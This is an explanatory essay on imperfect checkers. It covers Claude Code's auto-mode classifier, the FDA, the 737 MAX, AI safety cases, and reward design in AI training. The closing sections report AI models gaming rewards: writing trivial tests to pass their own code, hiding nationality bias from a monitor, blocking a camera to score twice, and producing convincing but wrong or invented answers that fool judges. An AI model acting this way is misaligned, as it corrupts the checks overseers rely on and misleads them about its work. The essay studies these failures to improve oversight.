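According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, a user can lift some blocks by describing the exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite a shared branch, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Other blocks apply whatever the user says. The classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. A user who still wants to take a prohibited action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

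An absolute prohibition makes sense if the harm could be very large and the action is seldom needed. When the user can still type the command themselves, a mistaken refusal is only an inconvenience, so even a small chance of a serious leak justifies refusing.

### When the check gives no answer

When the classifier returns no verdict because its reply is late, cut off or unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. Engineers call this *failing closed*, as opposed to *failing open*, which would let the action run.

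Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the check on it doesn't finish, is harder to justify than it seems. If the check failed for a reason unrelated to the action, the failure is no evidence that the action is harmful. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that this one is harmless are still 9,999 to 1. If blocking it delays work by a minute, letting it run is the better choice unless a harmful action would set work back by more than about 167 hours.

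Three reasons favour blocking an action even when the classifier fails to return a verdict. File reads and edits skip the classifier, so the actions it checks are riskier than average. The action itself may also have caused the failure, since a very long or strange command is presumably more likely to produce an unreadable reply. Most importantly, refusing does little harm when the failure is short, because the agent can try again a few seconds later and get a proper verdict. If the check stays down for a day, refusing blocks work for too long, and the user should take over the decisions. Claude Code can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

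A classifier can also decide whether to block a command without knowing what the command would do. For example, `rm -rf "$OLD"` deletes the folder named by `$OLD` and everything in it. If the conversation visible to the classifier doesn't show which folder that is, auto mode blocks the command. It lifts the block if the agent writes out the full name or the user names the exact path.

This is a good rule for a less capable checker in general. An agent with a legitimate reason to delete a folder can write the folder's name in seconds, so the refusal causes almost no delay and leads to a command that the checker can judge. The rule would be unreasonable if the agent needed a week to make its work clear.

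### Setting the threshold by what can be undone

The damage from a harmful action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Under the break-even rule, the checker should block an action if the chance that it is harmful is above B/(H + B). The table applies this rule to three hypothetical actions, assuming that a false block wastes one minute.

| Action | Cost if it is a mistake | Block if the chance of harm is above |
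|---|---|---|
| Changing a file that has a saved earlier version | 2 minutes | 33% |
| Discarding a day's unsaved work | 480 minutes | 0.2% |
| Deleting a customer database that has no backup | 100,000 minutes | 0.001% |

If 1 action in 10,000 (0.01%) is harmful, the checker should allow the first two actions unless something looks wrong. For the third, that base rate alone exceeds the threshold for blocking, so the checker should allow it only if there is positive evidence that the user wants it, such as an instruction that names the database.

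The default rules in Claude Code's auto mode roughly follow this pattern. They allow edits within the project and let the agent delete jobs it created in the same session. They block mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live services and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session, unless the user has asked for that exact action. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any.

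An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose a bad file edit takes 2 minutes to undo, but one in ten goes unnoticed and eventually wastes 480 minutes. The average loss is then about 50 minutes, and the threshold for blocking falls from 33% to 2%. The unchecked edits in AmPermBench therefore matter, because a running system may use a project's files before anyone reviews them.

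Being stricter about irreversible actions also works poorly if the checker can't tell good ones from bad. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked more actions when the request concerned a live system instead of a test system. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but it also blocked 35% of permitted actions, up from 9%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such actions instead of refusing them.

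Many users already decide which actions to check partly by whether they can be undone. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. In Vorwerck's customer stories, an engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare company, does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages, which the recipient may read before anyone can take them back.

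Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Testers in its own experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, but they saw those commands among dozens of routine prompts. Someone who gets three prompts a day, all about live systems, has more reason to read them.

Users can often lower the stakes instead. A backup makes a deletion reversible, and an agent working on a copy of the database can make mistakes without damaging the original. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limits what the agent can do for its user, but it protects against mistakes that neither the user nor the classifier would have caught.

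## Approving drugs, aircraft and AI models

A regulator decides for everyone who will use a product, but the company that made it usually knows far more about it. The US drug regulator, the FDA, therefore makes the company prove its case. Applicants must provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, according to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA refuses the drug without having to show that it doesn't work. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which happens often when the checker knows much less than the party it is checking.

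In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) recount that the outcry led Congress to give the FDA much more power. Companies then had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works and ended automatic approval. Since then, a drug has stayed off the market unless the FDA approves it.

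The FDA can judge a drug without fully understanding how it acts in the body, because it can rely on a well-designed trial. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so any difference between the groups should come from the drug or from chance. They also fix the analysis in advance, so the company can't search the results for a flattering one. A trial is a weaker certificate than a Lean proof, because a useless drug can pass by luck. The customary limit on that chance is 2.5%, half the familiar 5%, because it counts only chance results that favour the drug. *When the Alpha is the Omega* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2017) defends the convention as a useful tool, though many people call the number arbitrary.

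### A different threshold for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best limit for each of 25 deadly diseases. Their results were 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives 27.9% and 1.2% and sets out the method in full.

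The method sets B, the benefit lost by refusing a good drug, equal to the severity of the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, then dividing by deaths plus the number of people living with the disease. Severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They apply the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment to calculate H, the harm from approving a bad drug, which is 0.07 for every disease. Under the break-even rule, the FDA should therefore approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it has more than a 9% chance of working, and one for prostate cancer if it has more than a 58% chance.

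The remaining task is to turn these probabilities into a pass mark for a trial. In simplified form, the calculation for pancreatic cancer runs as follows:

1. Assume that half of the drugs tested work, and that the trial has 1,027 patients in each group.
2. Score the trial by how much better the treated patients did, in units of the typical chance variation. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a drug with the effect that Montazerhodjat and Lo assume scores 2.83.
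3. If both errors were equally harmful, the best pass mark would be halfway between, at 1.42.
4. Refusing a good drug is about 10.1 times as harmful as approving a bad one, so lower the pass mark by ln(10.1)/2.83, or 0.82, to 0.60.
5. A useless drug scores above 0.60 by luck 27.5% of the time. A good drug does so 98.7% of the time.

The small difference from 27.9% comes from rounding. The model, which counts harm done during the trial, also produces the figure of 1,027 patients. A larger trial gives more accurate results, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else. For prostate cancer, where waiting does less harm and the decision affects far more people, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group.

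The size of the trial matters about as much as the severity of the disease. The table applies the same formula to each disease at each trial size.

| Disease | Best false-acceptance rate with 1,027 per group | Best false-acceptance rate with 2,414 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.5% | 5.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 6.2% | 1.2% |

A regulator would misuse the result if it kept large trials for pancreatic cancer and only raised the limit to 27.9%, because with the larger trial a limit of about 5% already lets through more than 99% of good drugs.

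### What the calculation leaves out

The 27.9% figure is the chance that a useless drug passes, which is easy to confuse with the share of approved drugs that would be useless. Pharmalot's *Why the FDA should take more chances on riskier drugs* (2015) wrongly describes it as the acceptable chance of a bad drug reaching the market. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) explains the distinction. About 22% of approved drugs would be useless if half of the drugs tested work, and 72% would be if only one in ten works.

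The best limit therefore depends heavily on the share of drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the limit would rise to 51.2%. If 10% worked, it would fall to about 8.5% with the original trial size. The model also sets the harm of refusing a good drug equal to the entire burden of the disease, which would be right only for a cure. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be about 8%.

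The model omits some harms. Insurers and taxpayers pay for drugs that do nothing. If doctors learned that a fifth of approved drugs for a disease were useless, they might stop trusting approval, and patients would miss some of the good drugs too. Later evidence could also get worse, because patients who can buy a drug have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Companies would also respond to the looser limit. By Tetenov's rule, a useless drug with a 27.9% chance of passing is worth testing whenever approval would bring in more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial.

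An FDA official told Pharmalot that the analysis was "overly simplistic" and that the agency already had ways to help dying patients, such as accelerated approval. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency also adjusts the acceptable risk case by case. Montazerhodjat and Lo are still right that the limit should vary with the disease, but their figure for pancreatic cancer depends too much on two generous assumptions to serve as a rule.

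Researchers have since applied the method to medical devices, using patients' views to weigh the harm of wrong decisions. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) drew on a survey that asked people with heart failure how much risk they would accept for a longer or better life. For an imaginary trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit was 3.2%, close to the usual one. It could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Several device makers helped fund the work, and FDA staff co-wrote the paper.

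### Victims nobody can name

An agency may also weigh the two errors wrongly because it takes the blame for only one of them. Reporters can find the people harmed by a bad drug, but nobody knows which patients died because the FDA refused a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes those patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much emphasis on the harm it causes by acting, partly to avoid blame. In the pancreatic cancer example, an agency that counted only a tenth of the harm from wrongful refusals would demand a 50% chance that a drug works, instead of 9%.

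In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the damage done by the 1962 law. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after it passed. He also concluded that few earlier drugs had been ineffective, so patients had lost much more than they gained. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on drugs.

Later work weakened both parts of this argument. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s but also fell about threefold in Britain, so the law was not the only cause. The FDA also reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had ruled on 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective, far more than is consistent with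 Peltzman's argument.

Visibility can also push an agency toward approval. In a research brief, the Cato Institute (2021) pointed out that people see the number of approvals immediately, whereas side effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also usually campaign for approval. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm. Anyone can identify the victims of a drug that poisons people within days, but if a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, the people it harms are almost as hard to identify as those harmed by a refusal.

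### Approvals before a deadline

Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, has aimed to finish its reviews by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that approvals then bunched up in the weeks before these deadlines. They also found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

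Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA researchers replied that the data contained errors and that the corrected data showed no significant link. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data but stood by their main conclusion. Even a real link would not prove that haste caused the problems, because drugs with worrying evidence may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often.

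Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoided part of this difficulty by studying informal deadlines. In several countries, approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects. This supports the idea that officials check less carefully when they want to finish pending work.

Faster review may still be worthwhile. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews under the 1992 law saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most about 56,000. In its brief, the Cato Institute similarly argues that rushing regulators could help if they are usually too cautious. But a deadline also makes escalation harder, so an agency that is still unsure when the date arrives needs a rule for what to do.

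### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 two of its leaders at the time, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the new default would be one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs. They acknowledged that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argued that modern biology gives other reasons to believe a result, and that a badly designed trial proves little even if a company repeats it.

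Whether one trial is enough depends on what share of the drugs tested work. Suppose a trial passes 90% of good drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If half of the drugs work, only 2.7% of those that pass one trial are useless. If one in ten works, 20% of those that pass one trial are useless, but only 0.7% of those that pass two. To replace the second trial, confirmatory evidence would have to multiply the odds that the drug works by 36, and a plausible biological explanation probably isn't strong enough evidence to do that.

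The FDA's June 2026 draft takes account of this. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the usual 2.5% limit may be too loose for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial. For a drug with strong supporting evidence, the FDA may accept a weaker result. Prasad and Makary said the agency may still demand a second trial, for example if nobody is sure how the drug works or if the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

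The draft is not binding, and the change is smaller than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017. But the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that, under the new default, the FDA might have to explain why it wants a second trial, whereas companies used to have to explain why they had only one. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a concern that even one large trial may not reveal all the risks of a drug for a common condition such as diabetes.

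The agency also became more open to Bayesian evidence, which combines a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January, covers using Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis. The FDA had already approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, in 2022 after a Bayesian analysis that combined two trials. A company can define success as a set probability that the drug's effect is large enough, and Xtalks' *FDA draft guidance sets expectations for Bayesian methods in clinical trials* gives 97.5% as an example.

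A limit of that kind fits the break-even rule, which gives 97.5% when H/B is 39. The risk is that a company chooses optimistic starting odds. If it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the drug works, the trial only has to multiply them by about 4.3 to reach 97.5%, compared with 351 if it starts with odds of 1 to 9. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA still insists on limiting the false-acceptance rate only if the analysis uses no prior information. The agency therefore has to examine the starting odds as carefully as the trial.

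### Leaving Boeing to check the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

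Both crashes involved a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA had handed over much of the checking. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

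Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this test result. The company also had a reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

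The FAA was therefore outmatched mainly because it lacked information that Boeing had. Its engineers could have understood a program that relied on one sensor. But they had little reason to look closely at a system that Boeing presented as a minor addition, so nobody escalated the case.

Once the 737 MAX was flying, the burden of proof also shifted from Boeing to anyone who thought the aircraft was unsafe. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, it at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although regulators elsewhere were already doing so. It grounded the aircraft three days after the crash, when new evidence linked the two flights.

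The aircraft was grounded in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, and pilots train for it in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems, including later changes. It also gives the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf, and bars the agency from delegating checks of critical design features before it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA still relies on company engineers, but it has more control over what they check and what they tell the agency.

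### Safety cases for AI models

Regulators have no equivalent of a drug trial for AI models, because there is no agreed test for telling safe models from dangerous ones. One proposal is to require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator has to identify the hazards and argue that it has controlled each one, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

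*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls are strong enough to stop it. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the model is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is the easiest to check. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it fails at steps that any such attack needs. A regulator can then ask whether the tests covered every route to an attack and whether the model performed as well as it could. As models improve, fewer will fail the tests, and developers will have to use the arguments that are harder to check.

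An outmatched regulator may find a gap in a safety case without knowing how to build the model, but can easily miss a hazard the developer left out. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and left more than 40% of the hazards open. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

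The United States has so far chosen a weaker system for AI models. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. An outside auditor should be more independent than a Boeing employee acting for the FAA, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The commitments are also voluntary, so they do not give the government power to refuse a model that fails its audit.

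A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would give the government a narrow power to block AI models. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would first have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was not precise enough.

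### Who has to prove what

The table compares these arrangements. The mandatory safety case is a proposal, and the leaked bill is not law.

| Case | Who must prove what | If nobody can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| New drug in the United States | The company, that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | The drug stays off the market |
| New type of aircraft | The manufacturer, that it meets the safety rules | It carries no passengers |
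| Aircraft type already in service | The regulator, that it is unsafe | It keeps flying |
| AI model with a mandatory safety case | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The developer cannot release it |
| AI model under the 2026 US commitments | Nobody has to prove anything before release | The developer decides |
| AI model under the leaked bill | The government, that catastrophe is imminent | The developer can release it |

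One reason to make the government prove its case is that if nobody knows how to show that an advanced model is safe, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. People would then lose whatever good the models would have done. A court also makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons or because they fear blame.

But the developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, so the leaked bill would put the burden of proof on the side with less evidence. If a court required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, a model with a 40% chance of causing one could go on sale. By the break-even rule, that standard makes sense only if a catastrophe is no worse than doing without a good model. The word "imminent" is another obstacle, because a model may be dangerous long before anyone can say when the harm will happen. Waiting for clearer evidence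 is especially risky if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

The burden of proof could instead depend on the stakes. Developers could release most models freely but would need a safety case for the most capable ones. If a developer could not yet prove that such a model was safe, the regulator could allow a small release to selected users, with monitoring and a fixed end date. Drug companies similarly test a drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. When the period ended, the model would stay restricted unless the developer had produced better evidence, so the regulator would not have to prove danger to withdraw it.

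## What refusals teach a model in training

Refusing a drug keeps that drug off the market, but refusing an AI model's work during training also changes what the model produces afterwards. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times and a checker gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker regularly accepts a certain kind of bad work, the model learns to produce more of it. The effect is stronger than when a maker resubmits work to a fixed check, because every attempt that passes makes similar attempts more likely.

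Suppose a model can solve maths problems in two styles. Its clear solutions are right 70% of the time, and the checker can follow them, so it accepts the right ones and refuses the wrong ones. Its opaque solutions are right 60% of the time, but the checker can't follow them and accepts 90% of them, whether right or wrong. If each accepted solution gets a reward of 1, clear solutions average 0.7 and opaque ones average 0.9, so training pushes the model towards opaque solutions. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rise from 70% to 90% and think the training was going well, while the share of right answers fell from 70% to 60%.

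Outside training, it can still be reasonable to accept the opaque solutions. They are right 60% of the time, so by the break-even rule the checker should accept them if H/B is below 1.5. If H and B are both 1, accepting one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is better than having no solution. In training, however, the alternative is a clear attempt, which the model would learn to produce if opaque work were refused. A clear attempt is worth 0.7, so the same checker should refuse opaque work during training.

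A checker that refuses all opaque work also loses the opaque solutions that were better than the clear ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 problems are so hard that clear solutions are right only 10% of the time, while opaque ones are right 80% of the time. Across all 1,000 problems, clear solutions are still right 70% of the time and opaque ones 60%.

| Reward for an accepted opaque solution | What the model learns to write | Right answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted |
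|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opaque solutions to everything | 600 | 360 |
| 0 | Clear solutions to everything | 700 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Opaque solutions to the hard problems only | 770 | 18 |

Giving opaque solutions half the reward looks like the best choice now, but it may not be after further training. The checker accepts right and wrong opaque solutions equally often, so the model's opaque solutions could become nonsense without earning any less. Giving them no reward loses 70 right answers per 1,000 but removes this risk. A sound check, such as a proof kernel, would make this choice unnecessary, because a wrong solution would earn nothing however opaque it was.

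### When the reward is approval

Developers often use people as the checkers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually through a second model that predicts their judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. They reported that RLHF made the model's answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

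These figures are doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' work is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

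Other experiments show more clearly that rewarding approval can produce false statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward depended only on how far a model shifted a listener's belief, so a false claim earned as much reward as an equally persuasive true one. In one test with stubborn listeners, the model invented about 1 claim per game before training and more than 6 after 100 training steps. It also used false information more often after training with a stubborn listener than with a neutral one. A checker that is harder to persuade but no better at spotting falsehoods may therefore make the problem worse.

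In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths problems with known answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In one experiment, the only reward was another model's estimate of whether each solution was correct. When that judge was weak, continued training could reduce the share of correct answers to below 20%.

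### Solutions that only look clear

Refusing unclear work can lead to a similar failure, because a solution can look clear without being easy to check. A model can make a solution look clearer by using short steps and headings, adding a confident summary, or leaving out the difficult part.

Suppose the model in the example also learns a polished style that is right only 50% of the time. The checker accepts all the right polished solutions and 80% of the wrong ones, so polished solutions earn 0.9 on average, compared with 0.7 for clear ones. If the developer stopped rewarding opaque work, the model would end up being right 50% of the time, instead of 60% with opaque solutions. Clear solutions earn more than polished ones only if the checker accepts fewer than 40% of the wrong polished ones. Refusing unclear work is safe only if the checker can tell real clarity from polish reasonably well.

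*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations led AI judges that handle both images and text to accept wrong answers. Telling the judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The effect varied by judge, and the conservative instruction made one of them slightly worse. A checker less capable than the model it judges also gains little from answering first, since it often cannot find the answer. The paper did not test either remedy during training, when a model could learn to write explanations that a conservative judge accepts.

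### Training the checker on misleading solutions

A perfect check on the final answer does not keep a model's reasoning readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the checker harder to fool while teaching the model to write for it. They first trained a strong model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

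Their alternative is a *prover-verifier game*. The strong model is the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power judges its solutions. Each round works as follows:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", at random. A helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.
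3. They add the new solutions, including the misleading ones, to the verifier's training examples for the next round.

The reward that worked best penalizes unconvincing solutions, even correct ones. It compares each solution's verifier score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores at or below the average loses 1 point. If a solution scores above the average, a helpful prover gains the difference when the answer is right and loses it when the answer is wrong. The reverse applies to a sneaky prover.

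Another version put correctness first and worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to recognise mistakes. As with polish, the checker relies on a misleading sign, but here it learns to do so.

To find out whether solutions written for a small model are also easy for people to check, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. The contractors' accuracy on helpful solutions rose over the rounds, and by the end these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training. They got worse at catching sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Because the study tested only quick checks, people with an hour per solution might benefit less.

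The readable solutions were less accurate, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. The game achieved only half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% without it.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier had a tenth of the usual computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

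Kim and Lee try to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and a *translator* rewrites the solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

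The accuracy result is encouraging, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translations better. They observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured, which could be an improvement in style alone. A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer, so it helps someone check the answer but may reveal little about the solver.

Both methods require problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is right. The researchers can therefore tell which solutions are right even though the verifier is weak. For tasks where nobody knows the answers, they would have to hope that the model still writes checkable solutions.

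### Rewarding only steps the overseer can foresee

The trick may also be spread over several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for this case, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts step i to increase its own reward plus all later rewards:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

A step that sets up a later trick can therefore earn reward even if nobody understands what it is for. MONA replaces the later rewards with Aᵢ, the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

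rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what follows. A step that helps only through a plan the overseer cannot foresee earns no extra reward, so the overseer does not have to recognise the plan as bad.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three test environments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When the task was to sort a list, for example, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and then wrote code that returned any list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

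In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses did so 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher than this. It described English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

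The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, they never cheated this way and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

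MONA gives up good plans as well as bad ones if the overseer cannot see their value. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to reward it in advance, so MONA would probably not have produced it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules determine who has won. When the reward is unreliable, a baffling move may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer cannot tell which.

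How much is lost depends on how the overseer approves steps. The strictest overseer approves a step only if the overseer could finish the plan itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is usually too strict, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. They prefer an overseer that estimates whether the step will help the agent. If the overseer instead runs the plan and rewards the result, the cheating can return. In the loan environment, they based approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model, and the trained model learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries.

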